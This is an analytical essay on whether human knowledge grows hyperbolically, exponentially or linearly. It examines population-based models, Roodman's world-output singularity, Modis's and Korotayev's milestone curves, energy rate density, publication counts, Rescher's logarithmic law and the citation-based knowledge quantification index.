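His model has two parts. One is the theory of Thomas Malthus. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, summarize it as the claim that better technology before industrialization raised incomes only for a time, and in the end produced a larger population that was not significantly richer. Suppose that L people with technology A produce

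Y = A L^α

on a fixed amount of land, where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less. Income per person is then A L^(α−1). When it exceeds the subsistence level, population grows until income has fallen back. Population therefore settles at a level proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, L is proportional to A³, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

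The other part concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, however many others there are, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas. Kremer assumes that each idea improves existing technology by a percentage, which gives

dA/dt = gLA

where g is research productivity per person. Technology grows at the rate gL. Population grows three times as fast in percentage terms, at 3gL, and so

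dL/dt = 3gL²

Population (L) has a feedback exponent of 2. Since L is proportional to the cube of technological knowledge (A), the exponent for A is 4, and both quantities become infinite on the same date. As long as this relationship holds, a forecaster can use population counts to predict that date for knowledge.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as his model predicts. If technology had advanced independently of population, the slope would have been zero. When he estimated the feedback exponent instead of fixing it, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on how he weighted the periods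 and whether he included the years after 1960.

The pattern also appears before modern growth. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. In some versions of the test, the relation disappears for centuries at a time, for instance after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, but it returns.

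This regression has population on both sides and contains no data on technology, so anything that made population growth rise with population size would fit it. Kremer's second test comes closer to measuring knowledge. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

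By 1500 the five regions ranked in the predicted order of technology. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where hunters and gatherers had boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmania was fourth. It lacked both and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island was last, its inhabitants having died out thousands of years before. Kremer puts the chance of this order at 1 in 120 if population had no effect.

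Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, he needed a growth constant about six times the one from his regression, and the model then gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, compared with an estimated 0.36. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order without any effect of population on invention. Still, this is the only one of his tests that uses evidence of what people could do as well as how many there were.

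Andrey Korotayev's version, in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), lets people rise above subsistence. In place of technology it has S, the output per person beyond what survival requires:

dN/dt = aNS and dS/dt = bNS

where N is population and a and b are constants. More surplus allows faster population growth, and more people raise the surplus faster. Dividing one equation by the other shows that S rises in step with N, so population again grows with N². Total surplus is S times N and therefore grows with the square of population. World output did follow this pattern until 1973. Each doubling of population went with roughly a fourfold rise in output.

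### One hyperbola or several regimes

Von Foerster and colleagues treated two thousand years of population growth as one curve. They claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses newer estimates, covering 10,000 BCE to 2023, and reaches a different conclusion.

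He plots 1/N instead of N. If N follows C/(T − t), its inverse is a straight line that reaches zero at T, so departures from the hyperbola are easy to see. He finds that until about 3000 BCE population grew exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 roughly every 2,800 years. Growth then slowly accelerated along a curve with a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a steeper curve, close to a hyperbola, with a singularity in 2030. After 2000 the data no longer fit that curve.

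If Yakovenko is right, Elizabeth's advisers would have missed by about 1,100 years, because the growth that led towards 2030 had not yet begun. The speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If population had stayed on the earlier curve, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today.

Yakovenko's explanation also shows that the shape of a curve is weak evidence of its cause. His equations contain a "fitness" variable that drives population growth and increases as the population grows. He describes it broadly as knowledge, technology, infrastructure and living standards, but for the period after 1700 he equates it with the carbon dioxide that people have added to the atmosphere, which rose in proportion to population until 2000. The same hyperbola is therefore consistent with growth driven by accumulated knowledge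 or by burning coal and oil.

For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the straight line for 1/N with a curve that bends before it reaches zero:

1/N = √((T − t)² + τ²) / C

With τ set to 32 years, this replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Population has already passed that level. It was 8.062 billion in mid-2023 in the World Bank series he used, and at the recent pace of about 70 million more people a year, it reached 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. Growth on his curve also slows to about 0.4% a year in 2026, when the actual rate was about 0.8%. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

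The early peak comes from his choice of formula, which always puts the maximum at the date where the hyperbola would have become infinite. The data since 2000 show that growth no longer follows the hyperbola, but not that the curve after it must be symmetrical.

### World output in place of population

In his essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He considers output a better indicator than population of the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars.

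His model starts from the growth equation, with an added term for depreciation:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

Here Y is output, s sets the strength of the feedback, δ is usually negative, and B is how far the feedback exponent exceeds 1. Roodman then adds random shocks at every moment, using mathematics that economists developed for share prices. A plague or an early invention changes everything after it, and actual history is one of many paths the same equation could have produced. He had hoped that this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

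David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" fits a growth equation with random variation to historical world output. It estimates B, which sets how strongly growth speeds up as output rises, at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Starting from output in 2019, half of the paths become infinite by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side of that date. The chance that a path never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes that the equation is right, so it can't be used as the odds for the actual economy.

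Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with the model's prediction. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted distribution, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Since 1960, output has been lower than the model predicts. Random shocks would not produce such clusters of high and low figures, which suggests that growth broke with the past in the 19th century and again in recent decades.

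The gap affects the forecast date. Without shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Restarting the curve at that pace moves the singularity to about 2069. Roodman's own median date also moved later as he added data, from 2031 with a series ending in 2000 to 2047 with one ending in 2019. He posted the paper again in May 2026, but the series still ends in 2019.

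He thinks an infinity in a model means that something the modeller left out has begun to matter, so he does not read 2047 as a forecast of infinite output. He names three candidates: innovations take time to spread, people change how much they invest as circumstances change, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and natural resources. When he added resources to a related model and let economic activity deplete them, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests and could surge or crash. If it surges, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

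### Ancient numbers

All the long series rely on estimates for periods without censuses. Kremer and Roodman use figures from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published figures for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that scholars have copied and adjusted one another's work, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The database behind Yakovenko's early figures lists an uncertainty of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. For still earlier times, one often-used estimate is half a million people, but Roodman found that the inputs to the calculation behind it give 9.65 million.

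Random mistakes matter less than one might expect. Kremer notes that if historians underestimate the population at one date, growth afterwards looks too fast. This makes small populations appear to grow quickly, which works against his finding that larger populations grew faster. Roodman's median date moved only to 2050 when he lowered every figure by its full uncertainty, and to 2043 when he raised every figure by the same amount.

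For most of the series, output is little more than rescaled population, a problem that neither check removes. Roodman assumes subsistence income in 10,000 BCE, and for dates before 1500 without an income estimate he lets income move with population. Even where estimates exist, income per person rose only from $467 in the year 1 to $566 in 1500, while population grew two and a half times. The good fit of output over those millennia therefore adds little to the evidence from population. The two series diverge only in recent centuries. When Roodman fitted the same model to population alone, the median date was 2175.

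### When technology stopped producing more people

Population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and has since fallen by more than half. Population can represent knowledge only while better technology leads to more people, which it no longer does. In rich countries, families had fewer children as incomes rose.

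Kremer's full model explains why population growth eventually falls. In the simple model, population adjusts to technology at once. In the full model this takes time, so incomes rise when technology advances too quickly for births to keep up. Once people are rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, and population growth falls without any shortage of food or ideas. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also uses a single model for both the thousands of years in which living standards hardly changed and the sharp rise that followed.

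On this view, the break after 1970 means only that population no longer tracks knowledge. Knowledge could still be accelerating, as Francis Heylighen suggested, because parents now invest more in fewer children. If dA/dt = gLA still holds, where A is technology, L is population and g is a constant, technology should be improving faster than ever, because population is still rising.

That prediction fits the evidence badly. Population has more than doubled since 1970, so technology should now be growing more than twice as fast in percentage terms. Kremer himself cites Jones's objection that total factor productivity, economists' usual estimate of technology, grew at a constant or falling rate after the Second World War. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) finds that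 growth in surplus output peaked at about 4% a year when there were 3 billion people, which is also when population growth peaked. Roodman argues that correcting output statistics for unmeasured improvements in the quality of goods need not restore the acceleration, because the statistics miss such improvements in earlier centuries too.

The slowdown in population therefore leaves the knowledge model standing, but the lack of acceleration in productivity counts against its simplest form. Kremer's more general version survives both. With the values he derives, it is

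dA/dt = gL^1.2 A^0.4

so that each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. While technology still turns into people, this equation gives the same hyperbola as before, with population growing as L². If population instead grows by a steady 1% a year, technology grows by a steady 2%. If population stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero. Kremer chose the two powers to match both the ancient pattern and modern growth rates, so the match is no independent confirmation. But it shows that one law of invention can produce a singularity in one era and none in the next, depending on whether output creates more inventors.

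AI systems that do research could restore that link, since a richer economy can build more of them. The population record cannot be used to predict when this will happen, because throughout the period it covers, the only way to add researchers was to add people.

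## Lists of historical milestones as a measure of complexity

Head counts and output figures measure knowledge only indirectly. Another approach is to list major turning points, such as the first cells, the first cities and the internet, and measure the time between them. On most lists, the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Ray Kurzweil took this pattern as evidence that a technological singularity is near. The physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied some of Kurzweil's data, concluded from the same milestones that change is about to slow down.

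### From a list to a growth curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen lists of major events since the Big Bang, containing 302 dates in total. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history, timelines from a museum and an encyclopedia, a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself. He sorted the dates into time intervals that lengthen towards the past, chosen so that each interval contained one cluster. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones. The last, dated 1995, combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

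He then had to estimate how much complexity each milestone added. He started from a definition:

Importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

A milestone matters more, he reasoned, if it changes more or if the world stays as it left it for longer. Since only the greatest events make the list, he treated them all as equally important. This gives

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone i adds, ΔTᵢ is the time until the next milestone, and I is the importance they all share. With I set to 1, a milestone followed by another after 50 years adds 1/50.

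Nobody has a separate measure of importance to check this formula against, so "complexity added" is just another name for how often milestones occur. The formula also makes an invention's complexity depend on what happens later. Modis's 2002 curve put the next milestone 38 years after the internet, which gave the internet a value of 1/38. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, which shortens the gap to 28 years and raises the internet's value by 36%.

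### Three curves from one dataset

Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is 47% as long as the last. On the logistic curve, the additions peak at the midpoint, milestone 27.89 (around 1990), and then decline. A test of fit gave the logistic a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each curve is right, and 30% is much too high to rule out the exponential.

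Kurzweil plotted Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near*. He also drew a similar chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, from other sources. It has each event's age on one axis and the time to the next event on the other. He described the pattern as exponential acceleration and expected a singularity in 2045.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, argues that Kurzweil misidentified his own curve. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by its length, a step he took from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. For Modis's milestones, the best fit was

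y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date. This is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity in 2029 and a feedback exponent of 2.

Modis's exponential and Korotayev's hyperbola are nearly the same curve. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the previous one, the gaps shrink in the same way as a hyperbola's doubling times, so growth that is exponential in the milestone number is hyperbolic in calendar time. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, each gap is 51% as long as the previous one, compared with 47% for Modis.

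*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the dates in the first two columns below. The third column applies Korotayev's formula from 1995 onwards.

| Milestone after the internet | Modis, logistic | Modis, exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 | 2012 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
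| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 | 2027 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 | 2028 |

In 2002 Modis counted from 2000 instead of 1995, which made his dates about five years later. Korotayev interprets 2029 as a sign that the long acceleration is ending, and does not offer his formula as a forecast of ever faster milestones. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago, as it did for world population.

Modis argues that events have refuted the exponential, because it predicted five milestones by 2021 and none of comparable importance appeared. But he decides what counts as a milestone. He recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet, which he doubted. His 2025 list includes "social media" in the AI milestone. Counting social media or the smartphone as a separate milestone would weaken his case against the exponential.

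The evidence for a slowdown in the original data is also weak. The last four gaps between canonical milestones are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and only the last differs clearly from the exponential, which gives 29 years. If Modis had added a milestone in 1979, for personal computers and genetic engineering, the 45-year gap would have split into gaps of 29 and 16 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential gives. The 45-year gap also comes mainly from Modis's own list, because the only other list covering the twentieth century was Sagan's, and Modis considered its recent dates unreliable.

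### Finer lists, more complexity

The total depends on how detailed the list is. Suppose a list has milestones 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps are 90 and 9 years, so the first two milestones add 1/90 and 1/9, for a total of 0.122. The latest milestone has no value yet because nobody knows when the next will come. Adding a milestone from 50 years ago changes the gaps to 50, 40 and 9 years. The additions are then 1/50, 1/40 and 1/9, for a total of 0.156, so measured complexity rises by 28% even though the history is the same.

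Splitting a gap into two equal parts quadruples its contribution to the total, and an uneven split increases it by more. If the extra milestone had been 11 years ago, only a year before an existing one, the total would have been 1.12.

Modis partly addressed this problem by rescaling the lists so that they all gave the same total over the same period, reasoning that each milestone on a longer list must be less important. In the example, this would reduce 0.156 to 0.122. But the most recent gap would then account for 71% of the total instead of 91%, so the acceleration would look weaker. Rescaling corrects the level of the curve, but its shape still depends on the compiler's choices.

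Sagan's list shows how strong this effect can be. He compressed the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents about 475 years. From about 5,000 years ago to the Renaissance, nearly all his milestones are 400 or 500 years apart, or roughly one per second. Modis's formula therefore implies that complexity grew at an almost steady pace from the first Egyptian dynasties to Columbus. Modis recognized that the calendar format caused this distortion.

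Modis's time intervals create a similar difficulty. If a researcher divides the past into intervals that are each, for example, twice as long as the next, and takes one date from each, the gaps between dates will tend to halve towards the present whatever the events are. Modis chose his intervals to match clusters he saw in the data, so they are not arbitrary, but they make a regular acceleration easier to find.

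### Memory, selection and copying

People remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis raised this objection to his own milestones in a 2012 book chapter, which he quotes in his 2025 article. He wrote that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

A list of milestones can follow a hyperbola simply because people remember fewer events from the more distant past. If people remember one great event from about 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000, the gaps are 90, 900 and 9,000 years. The rate of milestones then follows a perfect hyperbola whose singularity is the day they made the list. Modis's canonical list has about three milestones for each tenfold increase in age, spread fairly evenly. The close fit of Korotayev's hyperbola, which accounts for 99.9% of the variation, is therefore less surprising than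 it looks.

Modis replies that people remember the very greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten any of comparable importance. This addresses forgetting, but people may also overrate what happened in their own lifetimes. Moreover, if only the six latest milestones shape the forecast, the hundreds of thousands of years before them add little evidence, and Modis is fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to very few informative points.

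Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and the first criticism he met was that this selection could be biased. He responded by gathering the other lists, and argues that their broad agreement makes the combined result more reliable. Pooling reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but it works less well against errors that the compilers share, and textbooks, museums and encyclopedias repeat much the same events. Modis also says that the other twelve lists influenced his own to some extent, and he assigned many of the exact dates in Sagan's and Boyer's lists.

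Korotayev offers a better test of independence. Panov compiled his list in Moscow while Modis worked in Geneva, and neither knew of the other. They shared no sources, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Yet Panov's list also fits a hyperbola, with a singularity in 2027 and a constant of 1.9. Korotayev seriously doubted both men's choices of events, but this agreement persuaded him that they had found a real regularity. He sees further support in von Foerster's population curve, which has nearly the same form and singularity date.

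The agreement rules out simple copying but not the effect of memory, because both men looked back from around the year 2000. The events may even hardly matter, since two lists with such different events produce the same curve. Old lists could help separate the explanations. If the regularity is real, a list compiled in 1900 should also point to a singularity in the 2020s, but if memory produces the curve, the list should point to a date soon after 1900. The agreement on dates also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004.

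Modis's later lists are less independent than the original thirteen. For the 2025 article he considered only human history and pooled 128 events, mainly from Sagan, Boyer, ChatGPT and a list he had made with a colleague. ChatGPT had learned from existing timelines. Four other scientists suggested one or two additions each, but they were responding to a list that Modis had already drawn up. In the new fits, complexity peaks at about the present and the next milestone falls between 2050 and 2052.

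Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, calls the method a heuristic, not a precise measure. He supports the idea of a peak by comparing complexity to cream in coffee, which is easy to describe before it mixes and once it has fully mixed, but hard to describe in between. The comparison is a reason to expect complexity to peak at some point, but not to think that the peak is now.

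### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, measures complexity by energy rate density rather than by a list of milestones. Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system per second for each gram of its mass. It is measured in ergs per second per gram, on a ratio scale. Chaisson prefers it to measures based on information, which he finds abstract and hard to apply.

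| System | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way today | 0.1 |
| Sun as an aged red giant | 120 |
| Plants | about 10,000 |
| Animals | about 3,000 to 100,000 |
| Early farming society | about 100,000 |
| Modern technological society | about 3 million |
| Jet aircraft | about 30 million |

The broad order matches most people's sense of what is complex, from galaxies through plants and animals to societies. But a jet aircraft scores ten times as high as the society that designed it. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire accepts that complex systems need a flow of energy, but points out that a greater flow does not by itself make a system more complex. His example is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the power of an old light bulb. The difference is much greater per gram, since a 1.4-kilogram brain scores about 140,000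 and a 30-gram, 100-watt bulb scores about 33 million, roughly the same as the jet.

Calculating energy rate density also requires deciding what to include in a system's mass. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and all people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, which gives about 500,000 ergs per second per gram. Including society's buildings, roads and machines, which weigh about a trillion tonnes, lowers the figure to about 200, far below that of a plant and close to that of a red giant.

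Chaisson does not use energy rate density to date a singularity. He is sceptical of forecasts, and he regards the coming technological transition as one of many in cosmic history, no more important than earlier ones. LePoire identifies a further weakness in the measure as a gauge of knowledge: it ignores efficiency. An LED lamp produces as much light as the old bulb from about 15 watts, and it contains electronics that the bulb lacked. The lamp took more knowledge to make, yet its energy rate density is lower.

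## Scientific papers and citation networks

Databases record scientific papers year by year, so a count of papers depends less on hindsight than a list of milestones does. The databases also hold hundreds of millions of dated items, compared with Modis's 302. But one more paper may not mean one more unit of knowledge. Researchers who looked for a better unit in the same literature have found growth ranging from exponential to slightly slower than linear.

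### Counting papers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pioneered such counts. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), he added up the entries from 1900 onwards in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarized new physics papers. Between the world wars the total closely followed an exponential curve, doubling every ten or eleven years. He also counted papers on the mathematical theory of determinants and matrices. Their total doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, after which the field gained roughly the same number of papers each year.

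Price suspected that the boundaries people draw around fields might create this difference. When a field is new, each discovery attracts more researchers. As the research front moves on, the older field keeps a steady workforce and produces papers at a steady rate. Science as a whole can grow exponentially while every mature field grows linearly, as long as the number of fields keeps doubling.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) covers the longest period of any recent estimate, combining four databases with data up to 2018. The cumulative number of publications grew by 4.10% a year overall, doubling every 17.3 years, but a curve with several phases fitted the data much better.

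| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that keeps rising. The literature grew slightly faster in the age of steam than it has since 1952, so this record gives no evidence of a finite-time singularity.

Even within this approach, the growth rate depends on what is counted. In an earlier article also called *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted the older works that modern papers cite. In one of their fits, the number of cited works grew by 9.35% a year between 1929 and 2002, doubling every 7.8 years. This method omits works that modern authors no longer cite, so it undercounts work from the distant past, just as lists of milestones leave out events that have been forgotten. It also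 fails for recent years, with the same curve falling by 26% a year after 2002, because authors have had little time to cite the newest work.

Price thought that the number of papers published in a year was proportional to the number of people doing research, and later evidence supports him. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who found that individual output, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen over the twentieth century and had mostly declined. *Growth of global science* (2026) attributes 36% of the growth in publications over roughly the last two decades to China, which was also expanding its research workforce. A paper count is therefore close to a head count of researchers, and it shares a weakness with world population because it measures the effort that goes into knowledge more directly than the knowledge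 produced.

Price acknowledged that some papers matter far more than others, but argued that they could still be counted equally as long as the mix of good and bad stayed the same. He had grave doubts that it had stayed the same in earlier centuries, and it may be changing again. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 in the OpenAlex database and finds 22% more articles by single authors but only 1.4% more by teams. Incomplete or duplicated records could explain part of the jump. If the jump is real, such an abrupt change in who writes papers makes it harder to assume that a paper still represents the same amount of work.

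### Rescher's logarithmic law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepted that the literature grows exponentially and argued that knowledge grows linearly as a result. His law, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* states it, makes knowledge the logarithm of the available information:

K = log I

With logarithms to base 10, a collection that grows from 1,000 items to 1,000,000 raises K from 3 to 6. Information has increased a thousandfold and knowledge has doubled. If information increases by a fixed percentage every year, K rises by a fixed amount each year.

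Rescher gives two reasons, according to a review of his book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He defines knowledge as information that people have organized into a coherent system, as in an ideal textbook. First, he argues that a new item matters in proportion to what it adds to the existing stock, so the thousandth item contributes a thousandth and the millionth a millionth. The sum of these contributions grows as the logarithm of the number of items. Second, he argues that organized information forms a hierarchy whose depth grows much more slowly than the number of items in it. If every heading covers ten subheadings, 1,000 items need three levels and 1,000,000 need six.

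The law's implications depend heavily on its exact form. Under a logarithmic law, doubling K requires squaring the amount of information. The reviewer writes that quadrupling it is enough, but that would be a square-root law, under which exponential growth in information produces exponential growth in knowledge at about half the rate.

The logarithm K also has no natural zero point, so its percentage growth depends on the unit counted. If each item is a ten-page paper and we count pages instead of papers, the collection grows from 10,000 to 10,000,000 and K rises from 4 to 7. That is an increase of 75%, whereas counting papers gave 100%, although K gains 3 in both cases. In Stevens's terms, K is at best an interval scale, so it does not supply the percentage growth rates that a growth model needs.

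The reviewer's main concern is that Rescher's measurements rest on judgments about which information is better, and nobody can measure those. The reviewer also objects that Rescher uses several ideas of knowledge that do not seem equivalent. Rescher first treats knowledge as informative truth that improves understanding, then as systematically organized information, and elsewhere as high-quality information. Each of his laws may therefore need its own definition. For example, of the two arguments for the logarithm, the argument from hierarchy concerns how deep a classification is, while the argument from proportions concerns how much a new item matters to people who already have many. Someone could accept one and reject the other. The reviewer also doubts that new data always make theories more complex, since a new concept can remove old complications, and gives electromagnetic theory as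 a possible example.

### The knowledge quantification index

Rescher inferred the amount of knowledge from the amount of information. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to calculate it from citations between papers. They used 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, from the Microsoft Academic Graph database, and 7.6 million United States patents from 1976 to 2020. For each year, they built the network of all citations up to that year and computed its knowledge quantification index (KQI).

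Wang, Kang and colleagues introduced the index a year earlier in *Quantifying knowledge from the perspective of information structurization* (2023). They started from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A paper stands for a belief, its references for the justification, and later citations for other scientists' acceptance of it as true. The index measures how much this structure shortens a description of the network. In their example, it takes two bits to pick out one of four unconnected items. If the items belong to groups that share part of their label, the average falls to 1.5 bits, so the structure saves 0.5 bits.

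The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each paper a volume V. This is the number of citations it has received, plus a share of the volume of every paper that cites it. A citing paper with d references passes on 1/d of its volume to each of them.
2. For each paper a and each paper b in its reference list, compute −(Vₐ/(dW)) log₂(Vₐ/(dV_b)), where d is the number of references in a and W is the total number of citations.
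3. Add up the results for the whole network.

A paper scores highly if many later papers descend from it and if it builds on papers with even more descendants. The content of the papers does not affect the score.

The number of publications grew exponentially, but their KQI grew almost linearly from 1920 to 2020. The KQI of patents also grew linearly from 1990 onwards, although the number of patents had grown more slowly. Kang and colleagues fitted a line and an exponential to the first 70% of each series and tested the forecasts on the rest, and the line was more accurate for both papers and patents. They concluded that new papers add less and less knowledge, and that 9% of publications account for 91% of the total.

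### Whether the straight line is built in

KQI is a difference between two entropies, so it may have a built-in upper limit. An ordinary entropy over N items cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 27.7 bits for 213 million papers. If KQI had the same limit, exponential growth in papers would allow at most linear growth in knowledge, and the result would follow from the definition alone.

The limit does hold if every paper cites only one other. But in the calculation that Kang and colleagues describe in their Methods, a paper belongs to all the papers it cites. It breaks into fragments, one for every route back through the references, and the number of fragments multiplies with each generation. Written out along one such route, from a cited paper back to a paper without references, the formula becomes

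log₂(W/V) + log₂ d₁ + log₂ d₂ + …

where V is the volume of the cited paper and d₁, d₂ and so on are the numbers of references in the papers along the way. KQI is the average of this sum over all citations and all routes. The first term cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of citations, which is about 31 bits for the 1.76 billion in the data. The remaining terms have no such ceiling. Papers in this dataset have about eight references each, and a paper with eight references adds three bits to every route through it.

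KQI can rise in a straight line even when the output of papers stays constant, because the chains of citations get longer. Suppose each generation consists of two papers, and both cite both papers of the generation before. After 100 generations there are 200 papers, and the KQI is about 51 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for log₂ 200. Each further generation adds another half a bit.

So KQI can exceed log N, and the simplest version of the suspicion is wrong. But KQI's steady rise may still have little to do with what the papers contain. If the average age of cited work stays about the same, citation chains lengthen by a similar amount every year, and KQI should rise more or less steadily regardless of the papers' quality.

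*Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, supports this reading. It derives the linear law from a standard model of growing networks, in which new papers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. The derivation doesn't use the content of the papers. It gives a KQI that grows roughly as N^(1/(m+1)), where N is the number of papers and m is the number of references per paper. With ten references per paper, this is the eleventh root of N. KQI then grows exactly linearly only if the number of papers grows as the eleventh power of time, and Fu and colleagues class exponential growth in the literature as a case where knowledge accelerates. That acceleration would be hard to see, though. If the number of papers grows by 5% a year, its eleventh root grows by less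 than half a percent a year, which looks much like a straight line over fifty years.

Missing references in the data could also affect the result. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that OpenAlex listed no references for 60% of an initial sample of papers, although these papers did cite earlier work. In KQI, a paper without recorded references counts as building on no earlier work, so each gap cuts the citation chains behind it. If Microsoft Academic Graph has similar gaps, and fewer of them for recent papers, part of the rise in KQI would reflect better record-keeping.

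The main evidence for the index concerns individual papers. Wang and colleagues found that it ranks acknowledged classics highly, including the laboratory manual *Molecular Cloning* and Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. This is a reason to trust the index for ranking papers within one network. But the claim of linear growth requires a gain of one bit in 1930 to be the same amount of knowledge as a gain of one bit in 2010, which these rankings do not establish.

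### Turning points within fields

Kang and colleagues also computed KQI separately for 19 disciplines and 292 subjects. Most of the resulting curves consist of several straight segments with different slopes. The slope for nanotechnology changes in about 1975 and 1999, while the slope for astronomy changes four times and that for archaeology six times. The number of publications shows no distinctive change at these points.

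To see whether breakthroughs caused the breaks, Kang and colleagues scored papers on a disruption index. A paper scores high when later papers cite it without also citing its references, as if it had replaced them. Breaks were more frequent when a field's most disruptive paper scored high. Kang and colleagues suggest that people notice the bursts of growth around such breaks and wrongly conclude that knowledge as a whole grows exponentially.

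Their method can't easily distinguish linear growth with occasional breaks from smooth acceleration, because fitting straight lines to a smoothly accelerating curve also produces breaks, with each line steeper than the last. Fu and colleagues had already reported that the growth of KQI sped up in 40 of the 311 fields, including biology and medicine. Growth in a field with six breaks is better described as linear between breaks than as linear overall.

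### How long conjectures wait for a proof

Kang and colleagues turned to mathematics for evidence that did not depend on KQI. They listed 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and calculated how long each had gone unproved. They then averaged these times within each year, which gave 32 data points with no significant trend. They took this as evidence that people acquire knowledge at a steady pace.

A constant wait between conjecture and proof is equally compatible with exponential growth. If the number of conjectures mathematicians state doubles every 15 years and each takes 33 years to prove (the median on the list), the number of proofs also doubles every 15 years.

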